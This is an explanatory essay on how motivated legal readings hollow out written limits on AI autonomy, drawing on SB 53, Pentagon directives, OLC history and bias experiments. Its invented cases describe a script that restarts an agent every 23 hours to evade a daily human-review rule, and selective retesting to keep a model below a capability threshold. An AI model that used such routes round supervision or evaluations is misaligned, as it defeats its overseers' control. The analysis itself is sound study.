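# Motivated legal interpretation and written limits on AI autonomy

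## Written limits on AI autonomy and who interprets them

A written limit on AI autonomy is a rule in a statute, military directive, contract or company framework that forbids some use of an AI system or attaches conditions to it. Autonomy here means that the system acts without a human approving each step or decision. Lawyers and reviewers inside the organisation bound by the limit usually interpret it first, often when the organisation wants to do something the limit may restrict. Motivated interpretation means letting a desired result influence how one reads a text, knowingly or not. It can allow conduct that the drafters meant to stop, without any change to the wording.

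Suppose a software company has a policy of "no deployment without human approval of consequential actions". Two days before the company is due to launch an AI agent that issues refunds and closes customer accounts without asking anyone, the head of product asks the company's lawyer what "consequential" means. If every refund is consequential, the engineers have to build an approval step, delaying the launch by weeks. If the word covers only serious and irreversible harm to a customer, almost nothing the agent does qualifies and the launch can go ahead. The policy doesn't define the word, and an honest lawyer could defend either answer.

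### The parts of a limit

A written limit has six parts, though drafters often leave some unstated. The lawyer in the invented case can interpret each one.

| Part | What it settles | A question for the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The fact that brings the limit into operation | Is a trial with ten customers a "deployment"? |
| Scope | The systems and acts that the limit covers | Which actions are "consequential"? |
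| Duty | What the bound party must do or avoid | Does one click on a batch of 500 refunds amount to "human approval"? |
| Exception | The cases in which the duty falls away | The policy has none. Is there an implied one for emergencies? |
| Interpreter | Whose reading counts | With nobody named, does the lawyer's answer bind the head of product? |
| Remedy | What follows a breach, and who can bring it about | Does a breach stop the launch, or lead only to a note in a file? |

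The trigger is especially important because a reader who decides that it has not occurred never considers the other parts. Even the central terms can lack an agreed definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a US military that is building AI into its weapons without agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. A reviewer who puts a system in another category removes it from the rules for autonomous weapons. When the regulated party makes that decision about its own system, it is called self-classification.

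### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a ban on driving over 100 km/h, sets its test in advance, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an "unreasonable speed", leaves judgement to the person who applies it. Rules are easier to predict and easier for outsiders to check, but they prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct. Standards can be applied according to a limit's purpose in situations that nobody foresaw, and they give the interpreter more discretion.

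Most real limits mix rules and standards. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a state statute on the most powerful AI models, applies to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold is a rule, but the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", and "material" is a standard. A developer near the threshold must judge which later work counts before it can apply the number. The legislature anticipated some of this difficulty and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year from January 2027, taking into account whether people other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

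### Four kinds of limit

A statute binds everyone it covers, and the organisations it binds cannot amend it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if the conduct is a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder or theft had a human committed it. The foreseeable harm from a single incident must also exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

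A military directive is an order from a department's leadership to its own personnel, and the department can rewrite it without the legislature. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. Putting a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a statute does not make it more exact. A Senate defence bill used nearly the same words about planning military attacks, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the bill did not describe the required judgement.

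A contract binds only its parties. An AI company can sell a model to a government agency on condition that the agency does not use it in certain ways, but the condition ends when the contract does. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), NSPM-11 orders "termination for default or for convenience" of contracts with AI companies that wish to restrict government use. Termination for convenience does not require the supplier to be at fault. The supplier's alternative is to accept a clause permitting all lawful uses. Such a clause is an example of incorporation by reference, since it sets the contract's limit by pointing to another text, here the law as a whole. The customer's lawyers are usually the first to say what that law allows.

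A safety framework is an AI developer's published document tying capability levels to required safeguards. The developer writes it, can amend it and decides when a model has reached a level. OpenAI (2026) describes its own, the Preparedness Framework, as including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Such documents can constrain their developers. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its coming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls.

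### How SB 53 turns a company's framework into a legal duty

Until recently, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025) and which took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train models above the law's computing threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

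Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, what mitigations it applies, and how it reviews those thresholds and mitigations before deploying a model or using one extensively in-house. It must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. The state does not set the thresholds and, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they deal with these risks.

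The penalty section makes the company's framework legally enforceable. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The California Legislature lowered the maximum from $10 million when it amended the bill. The same amendments exempted risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure. Developers instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

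A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model that includes summaries of its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". This exception applies only to statements, so it does not excuse a failure to follow the framework, although a company that interprets its own framework generously would presumably deny that it had failed to follow it.

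SB 53 lets a company change its framework, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require the same of a company that keeps the text but interprets it differently. An outsider might notice the new interpretation in a transparency report, but the report only has to contain summaries, and the company can redact it to protect trade secrets or security.

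The statute is also somewhat unclear about which document counts. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Whether California could penalise OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the older document depends on whether that document is also a "frontier AI framework" under the statute.

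SB 53 excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. OpenAI, which lobbied against the bill in 2025, has since asked California to go further and require monitoring of models during training and testing, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

### Who reads the limit first

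In the US executive branch, authority to interpret the law comes from the President. Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, an essay from early 2025, sets out the usual reasoning. The Constitution requires the President to see that the laws are faithfully executed, which means interpreting them, and the President's interpretations bind subordinates. Presidents normally delegate this task to the Attorney General, who by custom delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department. Each agency's general counsel ranks below OLC and follows its interpretations. The President can overrule all of them but has very rarely done so.

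OLC's opinions therefore bind because the office exercises the Attorney General's authority. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), its acting head traced that authority to the Judiciary Act of 1789 and called the office's advice "controlling". The office's earlier *The Force and Effect of the Opinions of the Attorney General* (1974) had concluded that the Attorney General's opinions had only limited binding effect on agencies and that the Attorney General could secure compliance only informally. An executive order from the White House (2025) now makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties".

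The binding force of OLC's interpretations matters most when other government lawyers disagree. *Faithfully Executing the Laws*, an article by Johnsen, a former acting head of OLC, describes a Pentagon working group that studied interrogation methods in 2003. Military lawyers and the Navy's general counsel objected to the group's conclusions, but the group had instructions to rely on OLC's interpretation, and its report recommended the methods.

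According to the 2010 memo, OLC generally asks an agency requesting an opinion to submit a detailed memorandum with its own analysis of the question. When two agencies are in dispute, each submits one, but when only one agency is involved, the first full analysis normally comes from the agency that wants the opinion. OLC's lawyers must then give their best understanding of the law, "not simply an advocate's defense" of the proposed action, and a second deputy reviews the draft. The memo also lists helping the President achieve lawful objectives as one of the office's responsibilities.

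Scholars disagree about how much restraint to expect from this arrangement. Johnsen considers legal advisers inside the executive an essential check because external checks fail so often. *The Law Presidents Make* (Renan, 2017) responds to this line of thought by arguing that internal legal review has always been a tool of presidential administration. In Renan's account, formal OLC opinions had a brief heyday after Watergate, when President Carter wanted to rebuild trust. They have since lost ground to informal discussions among White House, agency and OLC lawyers, where OLC usually takes part but no longer decides. Executive Functions credits OLC with often blocking presidential initiatives, but reports that the second Trump administration sidelined it and moved legal interpretation into the White House.

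The first people to interpret military directives include the Pentagon's general counsel and uniformed lawyers known as judge advocates. Their independence has also come under pressure. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top judge advocates of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and said he did not want lawyers who act as "roadblocks". Eleven months later the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance".

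Companies have no equivalent of OLC. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance practices but does not specify who must interpret the framework. That task typically falls to internal counsel and to a safety committee or a senior executive, all of whom work for the organisation that wants to launch the model.

### Why the first reading usually governs

A court can correct a bad reading only if somebody brings it a case, and for many government decisions nobody can. Johnsen lists the obstacles. There may be nobody with standing, the right to sue that comes from having suffered a concrete injury. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege, judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and litigation can take years. Secrecy may also keep possible plaintiffs from learning that there is anything to challenge. OLC's 2010 memo acknowledges that the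 office often receives new questions that courts are unlikely to resolve, and that its advice "may effectively be the final word". Columbia Law School's *The Role of Precedent in the Office of Legal Counsel* (2010) summarises a study by the law professor Trevor Morrison, who reached the same view.

For company frameworks, the barrier is partly timing. SB 53 requires no advance approval from the state, so a developer can act on its own reading and publish its transparency report on the day of the launch. The Attorney General, who alone can seek the penalty, would have to learn of a doubtful interpretation afterwards, from the published summaries, an incident or an employee. The act forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report violations to the Attorney General, but it protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.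 A company lawyer who only interpreted the framework might not be covered and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

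## How motivated interpretation differs from good-faith reading, amendment and breach

An interpretation is motivated if the interpreter would have reached a different conclusion from the same text and facts had they wanted the opposite result. A motivated interpretation can still be correct, since people sometimes want a result that the text supports. The bias can also favour restriction, as when a safety reviewer who dislikes a product reads a limit more broadly than its wording allows.

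An organisation hollows out a limit when it keeps the words and treats them as binding, but the conduct that the drafters meant to stop goes ahead. Motivated interpretation can cause this, but so can an honest mistake or a change in technology that the drafters did not foresee. A generous reading of one borderline case does not hollow out a limit if the limit still stops the conduct that the drafters mainly had in mind.

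### One rule, five cases

Suppose an AI developer has a rule that no agent may run unsupervised for more than 24 hours. The drafters wanted a person to look at an agent's work at least once a day. An engineering team has a job that would take one agent five days.

If the team has an engineer glance at a dashboard every morning, two lawyers with no stake in the project might disagree about whether this is supervision. Their disagreement over the unclear text is honest, because each would give the same answer even if the company wanted to cancel the job.

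Management could instead replace "24 hours" with "120 hours" and announce the change. An open amendment can weaken a limit as much as a permissive reading can, but it has a date and an author, and anyone who objects can identify exactly what changed.

In a case of open breach, the team leader lets the agent run for five days, admits that the rule forbade it and explains that stopping would have corrupted a hospital's records. Whether the company punishes or forgives her, the rule means the same thing for the next team. Goldsmith (2018), in *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering and the “Best View”*, mentions that presidents could similarly accept a demanding reading of the law and, if a crisis required it, act outside the law and face public judgement, as Lincoln did.

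The team could also use a gap in the rule, which does not mention the number of agents. It could split the job among five agents, run each for a day and have an engineer check the results, all without an unusual reading of any word.

Finally, the team could write a script that restarts the agent every 23 hours with its memory and task intact, without anyone reviewing its work. The company's lawyer, who knows that the quarter's revenue depends on the job, concludes that each restart begins a new run. If she would have rejected the same argument from a team whose project the company wanted to stop, her interpretation is motivated. Other teams can then cite her conclusion and copy the script. Agents may end up working for weeks without supervision, even though the written rule still limits a run to 24 hours.

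The restart script and the five parallel agents both take advantage of something the drafters left out, so it can be hard to distinguish using a gap from defeating the purpose of a limit. In *Torture and Positive Law* (2004), which discusses the ban on torture, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asks whether the person under a rule has a legitimate interest in going right up to its edge. A taxpayer may legitimately want to know exactly how much she can deduct, and a driver exactly how fast he can go. But Waldron writes that "there are some scales one really shouldn't be on," and a husband has no legitimate interest in learning how far he can push his wife around before it counts as domestic violence.

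One objection, from course notes at Pomona College, is that everything depends on how one describes the scale. No teacher should look for the exact line between flirting with students and harassing them, but that line also lies on the scale of ways to interact with students, which every teacher is on. The same difficulty arises with AI agents, because "hours between human checks" sounds like an ordinary engineering setting and "hours in which nobody would notice a harmful agent" does not. The drafters' purpose is a better guide than either description. Five agents with daily checks serve that purpose, and the restart script does not. If the drafters left no record of their purpose, a fair reader may be unable to tell whether an arrangement serves it.

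### The argument that limits fail when they matter

The case for treating motivated interpretation as a general threat to written limits has four premises:

1. The text has an arguable permissive reading.
2. Whoever chooses the reading answers to people who want the activity to go ahead.
3. The reading takes effect before outsiders can contest it.
4. Relying on the reading protects the people who act.

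A limit therefore tends to fail when it is most burdensome to obey. People have little reason to ask a lawyer to reinterpret a rule that is easy to obey. As the burden grows, they press the interpreter harder for a permissive reading. If all four premises hold, such a reading is available, nobody outside can stop it in time, and those who rely on it risk little.

The 2011 American air strikes on Libya fit much of this pattern. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 statute, requires the President to end a use of force 60 days after introducing troops into "hostilities" unless Congress authorises it. President Obama ordered the strikes in March without authorisation, and the deadline fell on May 20. According to Goldsmith, the White House Counsel, Robert Bauer, told Obama around May 10 that he had a "looming" legal problem. The Pentagon's top lawyer implied that the strikes could not lawfully continue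 past the deadline, and the acting head of OLC appeared to agree.

Shortly before the deadline, Bauer's office and the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, developed another theory, that the bombing did not necessarily amount to "hostilities" because its scope was limited, it posed little danger to American troops and it did not resemble the Vietnam-style involvement Congress had in mind in 1973. Obama accepted the theory and the strikes went on. Morrison (2011), in *Libya, “Hostilities,” the Office of Legal Counsel*, cites a newspaper report from June that, since NATO took command of the operation, American warplanes had struck Libyan air defences about 60 times and drones had fired on Libyan forces about 30 times.

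#### Can plain wording prevent this?

A text with only one reasonable meaning leaves no room for motivated interpretation. Johnsen writes that virtually everyone agrees the President must follow the law in such cases. But she adds that questions typically reach OLC when the law is not entirely clear and officials care about the answer, so the plain wording has usually failed to settle the cases that call for interpretation.

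Lawyers can disagree about how plain a text is. Goldsmith thought the wording, structure and history of the War Powers Resolution made it plain that the Libya strikes were hostilities, but he still acknowledged that there was "no clear legal answer". Making one term exact can also shift the dispute to another. In the invented case, the developer's lawyer does not dispute the number 24, so she argues over the meaning of "run". Clear drafting reduces the number of permissive readings and makes the remaining ones look more strained, but it rarely removes them all.

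#### Professional norms and reputation

Morrison, a law professor who has also worked in government, makes the main argument against the claim that lawyers will tell their superiors what they want to hear. He argues that presidents have a reason to respect OLC's norms of independent and binding advice, because a favourable opinion is valuable only if the office sometimes refuses to give one. As examples of refusal, he notes that OLC reportedly told the White House "no" on Libya, and that senior Justice Department officials, including Goldsmith, refused to certify a surveillance programme. In the surveillance case, the White House gave way only when the officials were ready to resign.

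The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman (2011) is less confident and predicts more rubber-stamping unless the presidency changes how it interprets the law. The Libya episode gives each side some support. OLC's norms held and it gave an unwelcome answer, but the President then took a more convenient one from other lawyers. Morrison cautions that the press accounts may be incomplete. He also warns that if presidents routinely chose other lawyers' answers over OLC's, OLC would probably begin to tilt its analysis to stay relevant.

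Individual lawyers can face severe pressure. Margulies (2008), in *True Believers at Law*, repeats Goldsmith's recollection that when he headed OLC and declined to approve a counterterrorism measure, the Vice President's counsel told him that "the blood of the hundred thousand people who die in the next attack" would be on his hands. Goldsmith could draw on OLC's traditions and decades of precedent. Morrison observes that agency general counsels lack those traditions. A company's internal counsel presumably has even less institutional support when refusing a launch.

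#### Later correction

Wrong readings do not always last. Margulies (2012), in *Reforming Lawyers into Irrelevance?*, notes that later officials in the Bush administration withdrew some of the sweeping opinions written after the September 11 attacks and that the Obama administration repudiated the rest. His best example of correction began in 1940, when Attorney General Robert Jackson strained the statutes to let President Roosevelt send destroyers to Britain. Jackson's opinion became part of a public debate, and within months Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which gave aid to Britain a statutory basis.

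Jackson's reading was open to this kind of scrutiny because the administration published it. A secret reading usually has to leak before outsiders can scrutinise it, and even then the rules on standing can keep it out of court. DeRosa (2018), in *National Security Lawyering*, describes how the Supreme Court ruled in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups lacked standing to challenge a surveillance statute, because they could not show that interception of their own communications was "certainly impending". The Court therefore did not decide whether the programme was lawful.

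Correction can also come too late. A new reading can stop an unsupervised agent's next five-day run, but the first run will already have finished. Correction therefore protects a limit best when the reading is public and the harm builds up slowly or can be undone.

#### Officials need advice they can rely on

Legal opinions protect people who rely on them because a soldier or engineer who seeks and follows a lawyer's advice should not normally be punished when another lawyer later disagrees. John Yoo, whom many believe to be the principal drafter of the best-known interrogation memo, complained that its vaguer replacement was "a disservice to the personnel, especially those in the field". Margulies thinks the memos deserve condemnation but opposes disbarring the lawyers who wrote them, arguing that they lacked fair notice and that such penalties could paralyse future advisers.

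Waldron replies that the need for reliable advice depends on what people are asking to do. Interrogators who set dogs on prisoners already know they are taking a serious risk, and a charge of torture would hardly surprise them. He also argues that a person facing prison has a claim to clear rules, but a government has no liberty of its own that vague rules could chill. In his view, the memo writers used the individual's claim to clarity to allow a policy of coercive interrogation.

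Protecting individuals who rely on legal advice is fair to them, but it also removes a reason for them to doubt a convenient answer. According to Margulies, Goldsmith came to see Yoo's memo as nearly a "get out of jail free" card. The argument about written limits depends only on this side effect, which is larger when the people who want the activity can also choose who advises on it.

### Does law constrain executives at all?

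The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think the four premises miss the main point, because legal limits do little to hold back a modern executive. Healy's review quotes the opening of their book *The Executive Unbound*, where they call the legally constrained executive "a historical curiosity". According to Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, they argue that Congress and the courts always lag behind events, and that the real constraints come from public opinion and elections. They mostly welcome this. Morrison reports that they describe OLC's proper role as "Keeper of the Presidential Fig Leaf", meaning it should supply a legal justification for the President's important policies.

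Huq replies with an example from the 2008 financial crisis. After officials explained that the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and pleaded for Congress to act. This was an emergency on a technical subject where the executive knew far more than Congress, so by Posner and Vermeule's account the law should have mattered least. Huq also notes that Congress attached conditions to spending bills that stopped Obama from emptying the Guantánamo prison. He concludes that law and politics work together, and that legal rules give political opponents something to use.

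Huq's examples show that executives sometimes comply with legal limits, but most of the examples concern money, which Congress controls directly. There may be no similar control over how an agency or company uses an AI system it already has. If Huq is right, the wording of a limit on that use still matters, partly because outsiders can cite it as a definite promise. But they can cite it effectively only if they know how the organisation interprets it.

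### What the interpreting lawyer owes

Whether a permissive reading is misconduct or ordinary legal work depends on the lawyer's duty. One school holds that a government adviser must give the best reading of the law. Randolph Moss, who headed OLC under President Clinton, set out this view at length in 2000. In a passage that Johnsen quotes, he grants that a reasonable argument may make an action less politically damaging or avoid embarrassment in court, but says that only "the best view of the law" can make the action lawful.

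Johnsen bases the duty on the President's own obligation to execute the laws faithfully. An adviser who passes off a plausible reading as the best one misleads the President. If both of them know it isn't the best reading, the adviser is helping the President violate that obligation. Johnsen does not expect OLC to be as detached as a court, but if the President asks for something other than the office's best view, its lawyers should label the answer accordingly.

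The legal ethicist David Luban applies a similar standard to every lawyer who gives advice, in government or in private practice. In *What Went Wrong*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Luban (2009) says that an adviser's basic duty is "to tell it straight". An article in Slate traces this duty to Rule 2.1 of the legal profession's model ethics rules, which requires independent judgement and candid advice. The article contrasts advisers with courtroom advocates, who may argue one side because an opponent argues the other and a judge decides. An adviser's client may hear from nobody else.

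Bauer, the White House Counsel during the Libya dispute, defends a looser standard for national security crises. As Goldsmith summarises Bauer's argument, lawyers in a crisis may offer any reasonable reading that supports the President's policy, if they do so in good faith and the administration explains its position publicly. Bauer supports this with detailed studies of the 1940 destroyers deal and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. In both cases, respected lawyers gave advice that was almost certainly not their best view of the law, and later generations have mostly admired the results.

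Goldsmith accepts much of this as history but doubts that it justifies Bauer's standard. The Justice Department can defend any reasonable position in court because judges will stop it if it goes too far. Bauer's standard would apply mostly where no judge is likely to rule, and he does not explain why acting on a reading counts as obeying the law when better readings exist. He also does not define a crisis. Libya posed no threat to the United States, and halting the strikes would mainly have made the campaign slower and riskier for its allies. DeRosa, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, adds that most things feel like a crisis in national security work, so an exception for crises would become the rule.

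The best-view standard also has a weakness, because lawyers with different methods find different readings best. Goldsmith compares two OLC memos on the office's own practice. The 2005 memo told its lawyers to focus on the original meaning of the Constitution, while the 2010 memo allowed a wider range of sources. Two honest lawyers, each following a different memo, could reach opposite conclusions. DeRosa concedes that no standard can guarantee the right answer, but she defends the best view as a "regulative ideal", a goal that counteracts the pressure from lawyers' clients. Goldsmith places himself between the two standards and admits that his position gives no definite instructions.

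Clark (2005), in *Ethical Issues Raised by the OLC Torture Memorandum*, offers a test that depends less on finding the single best reading. When there is a substantial risk that other legal authorities will take a contrary view, a lawyer advises the client adequately by saying how large that risk is. This test suits a company better than a government, because a company's lawyer often helps managers decide which risks to take. Under it, the developer's lawyer could present the restart theory as long as she warned that a regulator would probably reject it. But the warning would go only to managers, who may decide to take the risk, and would not help the people outside the company whom the 24-hour rule protects.

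Morrison sees nothing wrong with agency general counsels looking for the best professionally responsible defence of what their client wants. On that view, an internal lawyer can reach a motivated interpretation while doing her job properly. The danger is that the organisation will treat her defence as a neutral finding that the limit permits the activity.

### Tests that do not require reading minds

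Looking at things that leave a record is more useful than trying to judge what a lawyer believed, because people who study the same documents often disagree about belief. Luban thinks such talented lawyers could not have written the interrogation memos in good faith. Johnsen finds the memos indefensible as legal work, yet thinks Yoo sincerely believed in the sweeping presidential war powers he described. Margulies argues that ideological commitment can distort a lawyer's advice without any conscious dishonesty. Luban told senators that his own belief about the memo writers' state of mind was irrelevant, since ethics violations require clear and convincing proof.

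A reading deserves suspicion if it first appears when the organisation needs it, especially if it replaces an earlier and stricter one. The Libya theory emerged in the last days before the 60-day deadline. Timing is weak evidence on its own, because many questions come up only when somebody has a practical reason to ask. Morrison responds that lawyers should start early on questions they can foresee. The deadline was foreseeable from the first day of the strikes, so the theory's late appearance is stronger evidence than it would be if the question had come up unexpectedly.

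One sign of motivated interpretation is the omission of contrary authority. A careful adviser mentions the strongest sources against the conclusion and explains why they do not control. Luban's main example is a court decision calling waterboarding torture, which the interrogation memos never cited although any lawyer could have found it in seconds. An outsider can check for such omissions with only the opinion and a law library. But careless readers also omit contrary authority, and a skilled advocate can pass the test by citing the awkward case and dismissing it.

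Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model can carry out a cyberattack without help. A model fails to do so in a test, and the company records that it is below the threshold. A newer version then succeeds, and the company orders three more tests because the result might be a fluke. Either reaction could be sensible, but together they hold the inconvenient result to a higher standard of proof than the convenient one. Test logs can reveal this pattern if they include every run.

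**Secrecy.** DeRosa argues that lawyers reason more carefully when they know somebody will evaluate their reasoning. Goldsmith calls thorough transparency the best check on an executive that interprets its own powers, though he doubts that Bauer can count on it. In the historical crises Bauer studied, the administration published its formal legal position only for the destroyers deal. Governments and companies may legitimately need to conceal a weapon's range or a model's design, but they have less reason to conceal what they think the word "deployment" means.

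Johnsen suggests a reversal test, which imagines the same question with the opposite wish behind it. She finds it inconceivable that OLC would have defined torture as narrowly as it did if the President had wanted to treat detainees humanely and members of Congress who favoured torture had been pressing him not to. Her test is hypothetical, but sometimes a real comparison is available. For example, if the developer's cloud supplier charges a fee for each run, the company can be asked whether it paid for one run or five. If it insisted on being billed for one, it cannot easily tell its safety committee that there were five.

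The reversal test applies to critics too. Goldsmith, who withdrew some of the interrogation opinions, believes they were not obviously further from the right legal answer than the advice behind the destroyers deal or the Cuban blockade. He attributes their much worse reputation partly to poor workmanship and partly to people's views of the policies. Someone who condemns the interrogation opinions for stretching a statute should be able to say whether Jackson did the same for the destroyers deal in 1940, and whether the deal's help to Britain affects the answer.

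## Experiments on how incentives change legal judgement

Researchers can approximate Johnsen's reversal test by giving people the same text and facts and randomly assigning which answer each person has reason to want. If the groups' readings then differ by more than chance would explain, the incentive caused the difference. These experiments bear on the second premise of the argument that limits fail when they matter, which is that whoever interprets the limit is accountable to people who want the activity to go ahead. That premise matters only if this accountability changes the interpretation.

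### Law students with an assigned side

Practising lawyers are often too confident in their clients' cases. But they also choose their field, their firm and sometimes their clients, so they may have picked clients they already believed in. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, avoided this problem by studying moot courts, competitions in which law students argue a practice case. Over two years, students at four American law schools received their side at random. After competing, they "overwhelmingly" thought that the law favoured their assigned side. Legal writing instructors also tended to rate the more overconfident students as weaker advocates, so believing in a case does not seem to help in arguing it.

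These students had spent weeks working on their side, with a median of over 30 hours (Spamann, 2024). A company lawyer may have to answer a legal question the same afternoon it is asked. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, tested a shorter period by giving law students a side in a classroom argument and asking them to predict the outcome. Within 40 minutes of learning their role, they showed a substantial bias towards their side. The bias was no smaller when they were reminded that prediction requires a more neutral view than advocacy.

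This bias poses a problem for Clark's test of good advice, which requires a lawyer to tell the client how likely other authorities are to disagree. A lawyer with the bias would understate that risk while believing the estimate was accurate.

An earlier experiment, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), used a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony, judged what settlement would be fair, guessed what a judge had awarded, and then negotiated. Some learned their side before reading, and others only afterwards. The two sides' judgements were further apart when participants knew their side before reading. Apparently they had read the testimony from that side's point of view and could not easily set it aside later.

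Spamann points out that this experiment depended on a factual question and that the students played litigants, not advocates. The comparison is still discouraging for internal counsel, who always know their side before they read the file.

### Policy preferences and the wording of the question

People can favour a particular legal result even when they have no client to represent. In *Do a Law's Policy Implications Affect Beliefs About Its Constitutionality?* (Furgeson, Babcock and Shane, 2007), law students ruled on a hypothetical law that raised taxes in some versions and lowered them in others. The legal materials were the same in every version, and the students had an incentive to choose the ruling that those materials best supported. Liberal students were still more likely to strike down the tax cuts than the tax increases.

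Preferences can also affect whether a reader notices that a text is ambiguous. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010) surveyed nearly 1,000 law students for *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* and found that those with strong policy preferences about a case were much less likely to call the statute ambiguous. A lawyer with such preferences may see no reason to warn anyone that another reading exists. The link with preferences was weaker when the researchers asked whether an ordinary reader of English would find the text ambiguous.

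In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), the same three researchers, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, tested whether this change of wording also helps people decide what a statute means. They surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most in their first semester, and reported four cases in detail. In one, a man had sold a pornographic video without knowing that a performer was under 18, and the question was whether the word "knowingly" in the statute covered the performer's age. Students said which side they wanted to win as a matter of policy. They were also asked to set that preference aside and say which side's reading was better.

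Among students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85% thought its reading fitted the ordinary meaning of the text better, compared with 11% of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. When other students were asked which reading ordinary readers would choose, 37% of those who strongly wanted the government to win said the government's, as did 40% of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win.

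The pattern was weaker in some of the other cases, but it ran in the same direction in all of them. Both the preference and the reading used a four-point scale, from strongly or clearly for the defendant to strongly or clearly for the government. Pooling the four cases gives the average effect of moving one step along the preference scale.

| Question about the text | Resulting shift in the reading |
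|---|---|
| Which reading better fits its ordinary meaning? | 0.53 of a step |
| Which reading better fits what the drafters intended? | 0.48 of a step |
| Which reading would ordinary readers think fits better? | 0.21 of a step |

Asking about the drafters did little to reduce the influence of people's own policy views on their interpretations. Farnsworth and colleagues suspect that people assume legislators are sensible and therefore agree with them, but don't assume that the ordinary reader shares their policy views.

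The study has a few weaknesses. The researchers measured preferences but did not assign them, so some students may have come to prefer the outcome they thought the text required. Changing the order of the questions made no difference, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The students also tended to predict that courts would do what they themselves wanted, and the researchers found no wording that eliminated this tendency.

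A less biased answer can also be legally wrong. One case asked whether a man who offers a gun in exchange for cocaine "uses" a firearm. Students largely agreed, whatever their preferences, that ordinary readers would say no, but the Supreme Court had held 6–3 that he does.

For the AI agent that restarts every 23 hours, the company could ask its lawyer whether the engineers who work under the rule would call the job one run or five. This is probably a better question than what "run" means. Asking about usage would help less with a term such as "material modification", which may have no ordinary usage to consult.

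### Auditors paid by the companies they check

Like internal counsel, an auditor decides whether a company has followed the rules and is paid by that company. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five invented cases that accounting standards did not clearly settle. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The company group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the investor group. When asked what the right accounting would be, the company group also gave answers more favourable to the company, but this difference was not statistically significant.

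The eight-point gap is modest, but the auditors were under little pressure. They had only read who employed them, and they did not have to justify their answers to anyone. They also had reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

Two further experiments, each with 112 people recruited through newspapers and campus flyers, tested whether advisers know that they are slanting their advice. Participants worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each, and had to estimate the value of a company that a panel of professors had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenters a private estimate and earned extra money if it was close to the panel's figure. In the first of these experiments,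 the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

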